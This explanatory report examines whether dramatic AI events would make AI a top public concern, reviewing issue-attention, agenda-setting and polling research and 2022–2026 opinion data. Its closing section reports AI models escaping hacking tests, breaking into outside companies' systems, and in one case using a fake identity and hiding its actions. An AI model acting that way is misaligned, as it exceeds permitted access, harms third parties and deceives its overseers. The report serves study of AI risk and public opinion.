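# Forecasting how dramatic AI events would change public concern about AI risk

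## What salience is, and why events raise it and let it fall

Opinion researchers use the word *salience* for how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often expect that one dramatic, visible event, such as an AI system copying itself beyond its owner's control or a deadly attack using AI, would raise the salience of AI very quickly. Would such an event make AI a top concern, meaning the issue people name most often when pollsters ask for the country's main problem, and for how long? Political scientists and communication researchers have asked similar questions about riots, oil spills, wars and epidemics since the 1960s, and a forecast about AI has to start from their findings.

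### Awareness, concern and salience

A homeowner who knows that her gutters are full of leaves is aware of the problem. If someone asks whether the gutters worry her, she says they do, a lot, because damp ruins walls. That is *concern*, the worry people report when a pollster asks about one named issue. But if someone asks her, without a hint, what most needs fixing in the house, she names the boiler, which broke down this morning. The gutters have low *salience* while the boiler is broken, although she hasn't changed her mind about damp. If water then comes through the bedroom ceiling, the salience of the gutters rises and she mentions them first.

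The usual measure of salience is the *most important problem question*, which asks people to name, in their own words, the main problem facing the country. Mueller (1996) called it "something of a contest" because respondents have to choose among all the problems in the day's news. They may give more than one answer, but the question does not encourage it.

Public concern about an issue can stay high for years while its salience stays low. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, described large majorities of Americans, in every class and social group, who were committed to a safe and healthful environment but whose attention had moved elsewhere. The article suggests that once a society agrees on a goal, people tend to let their elected representatives decide how to reach it. If that is right, near-universal worry about AI would not mean that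 AI is about to become a top concern.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how attention rises and fades is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs. Downs argued that public alarm follows real conditions less closely than it follows a regular sequence of growing interest and then boredom, which he called the *issue-attention cycle*.

In the *pre-problem stage* a bad social condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually far worse then than when the public takes an interest; Downs gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, then brings on the second stage, *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*. Downs thought the enthusiasm arises because Americans expect every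 problem to have a solution that leaves the structure of society alone, and press their leaders to say so.

In the third stage, people slowly realise that solving the problem would take money, and also sacrifices from large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars, for example, cause smog and congestion, but people keep buying them for the mobility. Interest then gradually declines in the fourth stage, as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage, and its novelty helps it draw attention.

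The last stage is the *post-problem stage*, a "twilight realm" of lesser attention with occasional revivals. It differs from the first stage because agencies and programmes created during the alarm tend to persist (the Office of Economic Opportunity still existed when Downs wrote, after poverty had faded as a central issue), and because a problem that has been through the cycle almost always gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover. Forecasters therefore have to estimate both how fast attention falls and the *lasting rise*, the part of the increase that does not fade.

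Downs thought that only some problems behave like this, and that they generally have three features, at least to some degree. First, only a minority suffers from the problem, usually less than 15% of the population, so most people aren't reminded of it. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. For example, once television stopped showing riots every night, interest in the problems behind them dropped sharply. AI products fit the second feature well, because many people find them useful and some find them very profitable. The first feature suggests that mass layoffs, which affect many households, might hold attention for longer than an attack on one city. But Downs counted unemployment among the problems that only a minority suffers from, so to hold attention for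 longer, the layoffs would have to affect or frighten many more people than those out of work.

Downs offered the cycle as an observation, without a data series behind it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in the structure of the US government, reasoning that officials who take up an issue tend to found, replace or abolish agencies. They coded 2,071 such changes made between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times: public works in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s, energy in the 1970s. In the areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after it than before, broadly consistent with Downs's account. The busiest periods also coincided with the peak of public concern about an issue or came directly after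 it. But the study measured organisational change by decade, so a burst of public worry that lasted four months could leave no visible trace. It is therefore much stronger evidence for a lasting rise than for any particular speed of decline.

### Agenda-setting: from news coverage to public priorities

Most people who hear about an AI event will hear about it from the news. Agenda-setting theory concerns whether the issues the news emphasises become the public's priorities. It began with a small study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw during the 1968 US presidential campaign. According to *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009), they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians said. They also analysed the political news in the media those voters used: four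 local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. The voters' ranking of issues almost perfectly matched the media's ranking, which was based on the space, time and prominence each issue received. McCombs and Shaw published the result in 1972 and interpreted it as a one-way causal influence, in which people learn from the news how much importance to attach to an issue.

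The study could not establish that news coverage influenced the public's priorities. It ranked only five campaign issues in one town, and Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, is one of several critics who consider a rank-order correlation too weak for causal inference. The public may also influence the news, since editors watch their audiences and give them what sells. It is also possible that neither influences the other. Weiss notes that a major earthquake or an act of war can seem important to journalists, the public and the government at the same time.

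Later research has dealt with some of this. McCombs's *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* reports more than 300 published studies, including panel studies, time-series analyses and laboratory experiments. The vast majority of comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's gave correlations of +0.50 or better. For the 1960s, the correlation between news-magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question was +0.78. In Buenos Aires in 1997, the correlation between newspapers' and the public's priorities rose from +0.43 in September to +0.80 in October as an election approached, so the public can adjust its priorities within weeks.

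Heavy coverage sometimes fails to sway the public, and McCombs treats the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal as the most instructive example. News organisations covered it heavily and persistently, but the public did not judge the president's performance by it. His explanation is that coverage moves people who feel a *need for orientation*, which depends first on whether a topic seems relevant to them and then on how uncertain they feel about it. The correlation between television's ranking of issues and people's own was +0.05 among those with a low need and +0.55 among those with a high need. For newspapers, the figures were +0.29 and +0.68. People easily feel uncertain about AI but less easily see it as relevant to them, so heavy coverage of an AI system's escape from a company's computers might have little effect on those who see no connection with their own lives.

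Journalists also decide which side of a story to stress. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field grew from studying the salience of issues to studying the salience of their attributes. This matters for a forecast about AI because the same attack could be covered as a story about terrorism, careless companies or AI itself, and only in the last case would the theory clearly predict that people start naming AI as a concern.

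### Focusing events

John Kingdon, a political scientist, coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for the push that gets a known problem onto a government's agenda. He had in mind crises and disasters, but also powerful symbols and even the personal experiences of policymakers, and Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. His own book, Birkland, in *After Disaster*, covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and its narrower definition, from 1997, has become the standard one in research on disasters. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set it out. A potential focusing event

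1. is sudden and relatively rare;
2. does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future;
3. does that harm, actual or possible, to a definable area or community of interest;
4. becomes known to policymakers and the public virtually simultaneously.

The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a particular event will draw. Many disasters draw little that lasts.

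Birkland is more hopeful than Downs about what lasts after attention fades. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security worldwide. Downs also expected institutions to outlast the alarm, but Birkland's cases show that a single event can be enough to produce them.

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare and harmful, but it took weeks to arrive in the United States, struck everywhere, and was familiar to officials before most of the public had heard of it. Even so, it drew great attention. Using quarterly data from 1995 to 2020, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in COVID-19 cases went with almost 70% more entries on emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and over 300% more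 stories in *The New York Times*. (They seem to have read these percentages directly from the coefficients. On the logarithmic scale that such models normally use, the entries in Congress would double, and the rise in news stories would be much larger than 300%.) So an event can dominate attention without being a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Attention can also rise through what Kingdon called *indicators*, the statistics that document a worsening problem. When these accumulate fast enough, as they did in the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, DeLeo and colleagues see no clear line between indicators and focusing events.

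### Why attention is scarce

An event competes with other issues for the public's attention. Zhu argues that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, in which one issue rises at the expense of others. He notes that a network newscast ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. People have 24 hours in a day and can attend to only a few things at once. Respondents named no more than four or five important issues on average, even in surveys that let them name as many as they liked. Zhu also borrows from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk the idea that people deal first with problems that affect them directly and may have little "surplus compassion" left for the rest.

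He turned this into an equation for the change in the share of people who name an issue from one period to the next:

ΔP = b Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c Σ(Nᵢ × P)

Here P is the share of people naming the issue, and M is the amount of news about it. Qᵢ is the share naming a competing issue i, and Nᵢ is the amount of news about that issue. All of these are values from the previous period, while b and c are strengths that must be estimated from data. The first sum represents recruitment, in which people who were worried about something else switch to this issue because of news about it. The second represents defection, in which people switch away because of other news.

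If coverage of an AI event stops altogether, the equation's first term becomes zero. As long as the flow of other news is steady, the second term then removes the same fraction of the remaining mentions every week. If that fraction were 5% (a figure chosen only for illustration), half of the mentions would be gone in 13 to 14 weeks. This kind of decline has a constant *half-life*, the time it takes for half of the temporary rise in mentions to disappear. The decline also continues to zero, so a lasting rise of the kind Downs described requires some coverage to continue.

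Zhu tested the model on the three issues that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. News of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and later of the military build-up, drew public concern away from the deficit, and news of the deficit drew it back around the government shutdown of October 1990. The recession was an exception, because coverage of the war and the deficit increased worry about it. Zhu thought this was probably because reporters kept speculating about damage to the economy. News about AI and jobs could likewise lead people to name "the economy" or "unemployment".

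He counted four of the six relationships between issues as competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. He also had only 16 polls for 48 weeks, so around two-thirds of the weekly opinion figures came from straight lines drawn between polls. This evidence is suggestive at best, but much longer data point the same way. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) studied the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020. Competition between issues prevailed over cooperation and coexistence, according to CCR's note *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022). Zhu is the theory's author and directs CCR, the Hong Kong research centre that published the note, so independent confirmation would be useful.

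In 1995, McCombs and Zhu again used answers to the most important problem question, but to study the agenda of the whole public rather than how many issues one person can name. They looked at its capacity (the number of issues on it at one time), diversity (how evenly people divide their attention among them) and volatility (how fast issues come and go). *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda* (Camargo, John and colleagues, 2021) summarises their findings as a rise in both diversity and volatility from the 1950s to the 1990s. Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick later updated the work and confirmed the growing diversity, but found little change in volatility. They also objected to the method, which came from medical studies of survival, because issues can come back and patients can't. Camargo and colleagues expect five to nine issues to take most of the public's attention at any one time,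 though this range rests more on the psychologists' rule of seven plus or minus two than on a count of issues.

Their measure of this crowding is the effective number of issues, 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and each p is one issue's share of attention. Five issues with 20% each give exactly 5. If an event lifts one of them to 60% and leaves the other four with 10% each, the number falls to about 3.4. Those four have lost half their mentions although nothing about them has changed. This is *displacement*, the fall in mentions of other issues when one issue rises, because people name only a few. Displacement could raise mentions of AI after an AI event and lower them a month later, if a war or a recession begins, without anyone having become less worried about AI.

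### Four kinds of AI event

A *capability event* is a publicly visible incident that shows what AI systems can do. Four kinds differ enough to need separate forecasts.

1. **Disclosed escape or replication without victims.** A company, a researcher or a government reveals that an AI system got out of the environment meant to contain it, or copied itself to computers beyond its owner's control. Nobody outside suffers harm that the public would notice.
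2. **AI-run disruption of services.** An AI system, largely without human direction, interrupts something people rely on, such as hospital systems, payments or electricity. Any deaths are few and indirect.
3. **AI-enabled attack with many deaths.** People use AI to prepare or carry out an attack, and the death toll is large enough to be the main fact about it.
4. **Rapid job losses blamed on AI.** Employers shed jobs over months, and the public holds AI responsible. The blame is part of the definition; whether economists agree with it is not.

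An attack with many deaths comes closest to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and a disruption of services fits it fairly well if it is sudden and affects a particular place or group. An AI escape that a company discloses can meet the condition about future harm, but the company will often have known about it for days or weeks before the public does, and there may be nothing to film. Job losses would appear mostly in monthly statistics, and might build gradually like an epidemic rather than happen suddenly.

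People in AI safety often use *warning shot* to mean an event short of catastrophe that they expect to make people take a larger danger seriously. The term includes a prediction about how the public will react, and people disagree about whether that prediction is right.

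## Choosing the poll question and the threshold

Established pollsters put the share of Americans who saw AI as a pressing issue in October 2026 at 1%, 30% and 35%. The figures come from different questions, so all three could be right. A forecast that AI will become a top concern means little until the forecaster has chosen one question and set the level that counts as top.

### How Gallup asks, codes and rounds

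The American polling company Gallup asks the "most important problem" question every month. The question is especially useful because its long record lets a forecaster compare an AI event with decades of other events. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* page includes answers going back to August 1945 for a follow-up question about which party could better handle the problem.

For the results in Gallup (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,200 adults between July 1 and 19, 2026, and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. Gallup then sorted the answers into nearly fifty categories, weighted the sample to match the adult population, and rounded each share to a whole percentage. An asterisk stands for a share below 0.5%.

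Gallup counts every problem a person names, so someone who says "inflation, and I suppose AI" counts fully towards both. The shares added up to 133% in July and 137% in October, so the average respondent gave about 1.3 or 1.4 answers.

AI has no category of its own. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about social media or surveillance. Some answers about AI could also be counted in other categories. "AI is taking our jobs" might go under "Unemployment/Jobs", and fear of an AI-assisted attack under "Terrorism" or "National security". But those three categories had only 1% each in September 2026, so they could not have included many people worried about AI. The cost of living had 13%, and could include more of them if people blame data centres for their electricity bills.

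Rounding matters a lot at this level. In July the technology category got an asterisk, which stood for about three people out of 1,200 after weighting. A published 1% in a sample that size can mean anywhere from 6 to 17 people. One extra respondent could therefore turn an asterisk into a 1%, and a newspaper could report that concern had risen.

The size of the top answer also depends on how finely the pollster sorts the answers. Shin (2025), in *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, analysed 10,492 answers to a similar open question, which the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis asked in six surveys between October 2023 and May 2025. Shin grouped answers only when their wording matched exactly, so "immigration" and "illegal immigration" counted separately. "Inflation" came first in every survey, with 6.1% to 7.5% of answers. By that method,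 AI could rank first with 8%, a share that would have put it far behind the leaders in Gallup's October table.

Shin also borrows an explanation from the political scientist John Zaller, who held that people answer survey questions from the "top of the head", using whatever considerations come to mind most easily. This makes their answers a fairly good measure of salience, though a weaker one of settled priorities. It is also a reason to expect answers to shift quickly after an event that everybody has just seen on the news.

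### Importance and being a problem

The best-known objection to the question is that the answers mix how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem they think it is at the moment, as the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005). A voter might care about national defence more than anything else but never mention it in peacetime, because nothing seems to be wrong with it. If a war then goes badly, she names it at once, although she cares about it no more than before. On this view, Gallup's series can rise without people attaching more importance to an issue, and it can stay near zero for an issue they consider important.

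Asking for the most important *issue* instead does not avoid the objection. Will Jennings and Wlezien found in *Distinguishing Between Most Important Problems and Issues?* (2011) that the two wordings produce much the same answers, apparently because people who are asked about issues think of problems anyway. Series with either wording are therefore roughly comparable.

The objection is less serious than it sounds for forecasting the effect of an AI event, because such an event would raise mentions of AI mainly by making AI look like a problem, which is what Gallup's question measures. The objection still limits what can be concluded from the result. If 20% of Americans named AI, it would not follow that 20% would change their vote over it. If the share fell back after a company fixed the fault, people might simply think the problem had been solved.

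### October 2026 in three questions

The 35% comes from AP-NORC, the polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), it surveyed 1,119 adults on October 8–12, and 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote. This figure may describe registered voters only, because the same article gives 64% for the Iran war, while EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives 62% among all adults. The 30% is the share of registered voters who called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress when Gallup asked them to rate a list of issues on October 1–19. Both surveys used *closed-list questions*, which ask people to choose or rate issues that the pollster supplies.

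AI is not the only issue whose share depends so heavily on the question:

| Issue | Gallup, open question | AP-NORC, important to vote | Gallup, extremely important to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 17% | 84% | – |
| Iran war | 7% (September, "War in the Middle East") | 64% | 47% |
| AI | 1% ("Advancement of computers/technology") | 35% | 30% (data-centre construction) |

Most of the gap between 1% and 35% probably arises because the AP-NORC question mentions AI and lets people call as many issues important as they like. With 85% choosing the economy, 84% the cost of living and 69% health care, the typical respondent chose several issues and could add AI without dropping another. On Gallup's open question, respondents have to think of AI unaided and rank it above almost every other problem they think of. The questions also have different subjects, since an issue can matter to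 somebody's vote without being the country's main problem.

Questions without a list of answers can still produce high figures. In Ipsos' *Americans’ economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026), 54% of registered voters cited the economy and high prices when asked to describe the most important factors in their vote. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July for the *one* issue they would most like to hear candidates talk about, and 15% named the cost of living, much closer to Gallup's 17%. Asking for only one issue seems to lower the figures a great deal, as does reporting prices separately from the rest of the economy. Pew published only answers that reached 4%, and AI was not among them.

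The 30% needs a different explanation because it measures concern about data centres rather than AI in general. People can oppose a data centre near their home because of noise, water or power bills without any view on whether AI systems are dangerous. EconoTimes also reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, by Desjardins and Anderson, describes opposition to the centres as uniting voters in a divided year, with candidates racing to respond. "Extremely important" is also a stricter test than "among the most important". That 30% of voters chose it suggests that data centres had become a live political issue in their own right, but it is very weak evidence of how the same voters would react to an AI system escaping from a laboratory.

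Even so, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list, ahead of data centres (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

Questions about AI alone give even higher figures. AP-NORC found that eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of respondents considered guardrails on AI important. These figures measure concern, but they have little room to rise. An AI disaster could raise the 91% to 100% at most, whereas it could multiply Gallup's 1% many times over. The open question is therefore much better for detecting the effect of an event.

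People may worry about something in their own lives without naming it as the country's main problem. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In the same month, 1% of adults named technology as the country's main problem and 1% named unemployment.

### Expecting extinction and ranking other issues higher

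A poll by the American magazine The Argument is evidence that some people name other issues despite having thought about what AI could do. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

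Voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI in their top two issues, only about 2% both expected it and ranked AI that high. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, between 5% and 6% ranked AI in their top two, or about 4% of all voters. The figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough.

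The headline's "don't care" goes too far. People can care a lot about an issue without naming it in their top two, and some who call extinction likely may be expressing a general unease or thinking of a distant century. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see effects in their lives, and that opinion can move fast once they do. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the ruling was overturned.

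If Jain is right, low salience before an event is a poor guide to salience afterwards, and persuading more people that AI could cause extinction would do little by itself to make AI a top concern. The comparison with abortion is limited, though, because the end of *Roe* changed the law for millions of people, whereas an AI escape without victims would change nothing that most voters could notice.

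The Argument's 6% is higher than Gallup's 1% partly because The Argument allowed respondents two issues. Its result also shows that a limit of two is enough to remove most of the 35% that AP-NORC found, although the polls were four months apart and used different samples.

### How small a change a poll can detect

A poll's published margin of error, such as Gallup's ±4 points, applies to shares near 50%. For small shares the margin is narrower. For a simple random sample, the usual formula at the 95% confidence level is

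margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people interviewed. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.6 points either way.

Weighting increases the margin of error. When some respondents count for more than others, the sample carries only as much information as a smaller unweighted one, and pollsters express the loss as a *design effect*. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) gives an example with 1,289 registered voters and a design effect of 1.82. Without weighting, the margin for a 50% share would be 2.7 points, and multiplying it by the square root of 1.82 gives the published 3.7. Gallup does not state its design effect in the July results, but a margin of ±4 points for 1,200 people, against 2.8 without weighting, implies a value of about 2. (Because Gallup rounds the margin, the true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5.) With a design effect of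 2, a thousand interviews carry as much information as 500 unweighted ones, and the margin for a 1% share grows to 0.9 points.

The formula is also unreliable when only about ten people chose the answer in question, because it treats errors upwards and downwards as equally likely. Before weighting, an exact calculation gives a range of 0.5% to 1.8% for 10 people out of 1,000, and 0.3% to 2.3% for 5 out of 500.

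Detecting a change means comparing two polls, and both have sampling error. If the first poll shows 1%, the second would have to show about 2.1% for the difference to be statistically significant in unweighted samples of 1,000, or about 2.7% with a design effect of 2. Gallup rounds to whole percentages, so its figure would have to be 3%. A reading of 2% after an AI event is weak evidence of a rise unless later polls repeat it. A true rise to 2.7% would go undetected about half the time, because sampling error would put the measured share below 2.7% about as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true share would have to reach nearly 4%.

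Averaging three monthly polls before an event and three after it could reveal a rise from 1% to about 1.9%, if the unrounded counts are available. But a three-week burst of attention would disappear in such an average.

Gallup's polling schedule can also miss a short burst of concern. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* describes a poll that ended on February 16, 2026, twelve days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next interviews began on March 2. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 5% in March and 8% in April, a change far too large to be sampling error. Those March interviews began two days after the attack, but if an event happened the day after interviewing ended, up to two weeks of the initial alarm could pass before Gallup interviewed anyone.

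### How high AI would have to rise

The largest single category in Gallup's October 2026 table was "The government/Poor leadership", with 26%. The cost of living followed with 17% and the economy in general with 15%. AI would have become the top concern if more than 26% of Americans had named it and nothing else had changed.

The share AI would need to take first place varies, however. The government category led in every month from January to October 2026, with shares ranging from 25% in August to 32% in January. An AI event could also lower the share needed by displacing other answers. If the total stayed at 137 answers per 100 people and AI took mentions from every other category in proportion to that category's size, government would lose roughly four points and AI would draw level with it at about 22%. The share needed would stay at 26% if people added AI to the answers they would have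 given anyway, and it could rise if they blamed the government for failing to prevent the event. A forecaster can reasonably assume that AI would take first place somewhere between 22% and 32%, more likely near the middle of that range than at the ends.

Immigration's share rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, but even after doubling it was still nine points behind government. By May it had fallen to 8%.

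The choice of categories affects the ranking of issues as much as changes in opinion do. Gallup also publishes the share of people who name at least one economic problem. It was 31% in September, one point above government, and it reached 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. Other pollsters put the economy first because they group answers differently or offer a list. In Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026), 33% of voters named the economy in May and 24% named foreign affairs, which came second only because the category combined Iran, foreign policy and war. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation has been the top issue in its series for four years. YouGov has people choose from a list, and lists of policy issues don't usually include poor leadership.

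The definition of *top concern* used here therefore needs three details:

- Only single categories count, and Gallup's combined economic and non-economic figures do not.
- AI's share is the share of "Advancement of computers/technology", or of a category that names AI if Gallup creates one.
- The published whole percentages decide the matter, and a tie for first place does not count as first.

Forecasting questions that resolve on Gallup's table need rules of this kind because sampling error alone can decide a close result. With about 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 2, AI would need to lead government by around six points in the poll before we could be confident that it also led among all Americans.

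Ranking first is a high threshold, so a forecast should also give the chances of AI reaching lower ones. In a single poll, 3% would be the lowest reading that clearly indicated an effect. A reading of 10% would have matched immigration, which ranked fourth in September 2026, and 18% would have put AI second in October, ahead of the cost of living.

### Measures for other countries and shorter periods

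For Britain the nearest equivalent is the Ipsos Issues Index. Each month Ipsos asks about 1,000 British adults, also without a list, for the most important issue facing the country and then for other important issues. It usually publishes the two sets of answers combined. Because the second question prompts people for more answers, shares run higher than Gallup's and a minor issue is more likely to appear. This makes the index good for detecting the early effect of an AI event on British opinion. But a 26% share in the index isn't comparable to 26% at Gallup, so forecasters need to use the index's own results to work out what share would put an issue first.

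Comparisons across many countries became possible only in 2025, when Gallup added an open question to its World Poll about the most important problem "your country is facing currently". Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries between March and October of that year. Politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries. The World Poll could show whether AI ranks higher in some countries than in others, but because its interviews were spread over eight months, it could not track a rise and fall in concern within weeks.

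For that, a forecaster can use daily data on news coverage and internet searches, though these don't measure opinion. Counts of news stories measure what journalists publish, which in agenda-setting theory is a cause of salience. These counts are best for dating an event, comparing how much coverage different events received, and supplying the quantities of news in Zhu's equation. They depend on the search terms. A count of stories containing "AI" will include stories about product launches and share prices, which can easily outnumber stories about danger.

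Search data reflect the public more directly, because they record what people chose to look up. Google Trends, the most common source, gives relative figures, with the busiest moment in the chosen period set to 100. It can therefore show how long searches took to fall by half, even in a burst too short for a monthly poll to track, but it can't show what share of the population was searching. Curiosity may also fade faster than worry. Someone who has read about an AI-run attack on a hospital has little reason to search for it again the following week, but may still name AI when Gallup calls.

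## What AI events have done to public concern so far, 2022 to 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody died and few people outside the industry could have noticed any harm, so these count here as disclosed escapes without victims. Gallup asked its "most important problem" question shortly before and shortly after the disclosures, so they are the closest thing yet to a direct test of the expectation that a capability event would make AI a top concern.

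### From ChatGPT to June 2026

Worry about AI rose quickly in the nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Two public warnings came between those surveys. In March 2023 an open letter called for AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's figures don't show how much of the rise came from these warnings and how much from ChatGPT itself, which millions of people had tried by then. The share stayed near its new level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

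AI still did not become a leading issue. By October 2026, inflation had been the top issue in YouGov's series for four years, from before ChatGPT came out and through both warnings. Answers to an open question about what the government should work on were also steady. According to AP-NORC (2025), 76% of Americans mentioned at least one economic policy issue in 2023, 75% in 2024 and 71% in 2025. Immigration was mentioned by 44% in 2025.

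Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck with surveys from December 2025 to March 2026, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance but found that it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Blue Rose tests campaign messages for Democrats, and it argues in the slides that candidates should talk about AI in populist economic terms. The firm therefore has some interest in presenting AI as a rising issue, but no obvious interest in ranking it low.

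According to the same slides, 56% of respondents in March 2026 were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about this happening for any reason. Anyone with the first concern should also have the second. The most likely explanation is that mentioning AI brought to mind a worry that the general question didn't. Pollsters may therefore be measuring some concern that hardly existed before they asked about it.

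Gallup's monthly figures allow a rough check on earlier attempts to raise the alarm. On October 22, 2025, a group of AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders called for a ban on developing "superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* that the public generally agreed with the letter, according to polling by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. In Gallup's next survey, conducted from November 3 to 25, under 0.5% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem.

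The second attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. It also disclosed that its AI system, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Gallup interviews from June 1 to 15, the share of Americans naming AI as a national problem was again under 0.5%. Neither result is surprising, because a letter or a company statement is a weak event compared with a break-in. But the results suggest that Americans can agree with a warning about AI without starting to name AI as a national problem.

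Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to be a major issue for voters either. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% chose AI or data centres (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. This roughly matched what The Argument found among voters a few weeks later, when 6% put AI in their top two issues.

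### The disclosures of July and August 2026

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On July 21, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. Its models had got out of a closed test of their hacking abilities and searched for information that would help them pass it. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Axios reported that the agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs.

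Anthropic followed with its own disclosure on July 30. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into outside organisations. A few days later, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, disclosed two more cases. In one, on July 28, Anthropic's Mythos 5 fooled people with a fake identity, hacked into a system and tried to hide what it had done. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

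A less dramatic case, involving Meta, became public on August 5. Irregular, a contractor that tests Meta's models, had mistakenly given one of them internet access, and the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters for *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that the fault was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved neither an escape nor a sophisticated attack. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports that only OpenAI's first case involved a model escaping from a closed test onto the internet. In the others, the testers had given the model access, on purpose or by accident.

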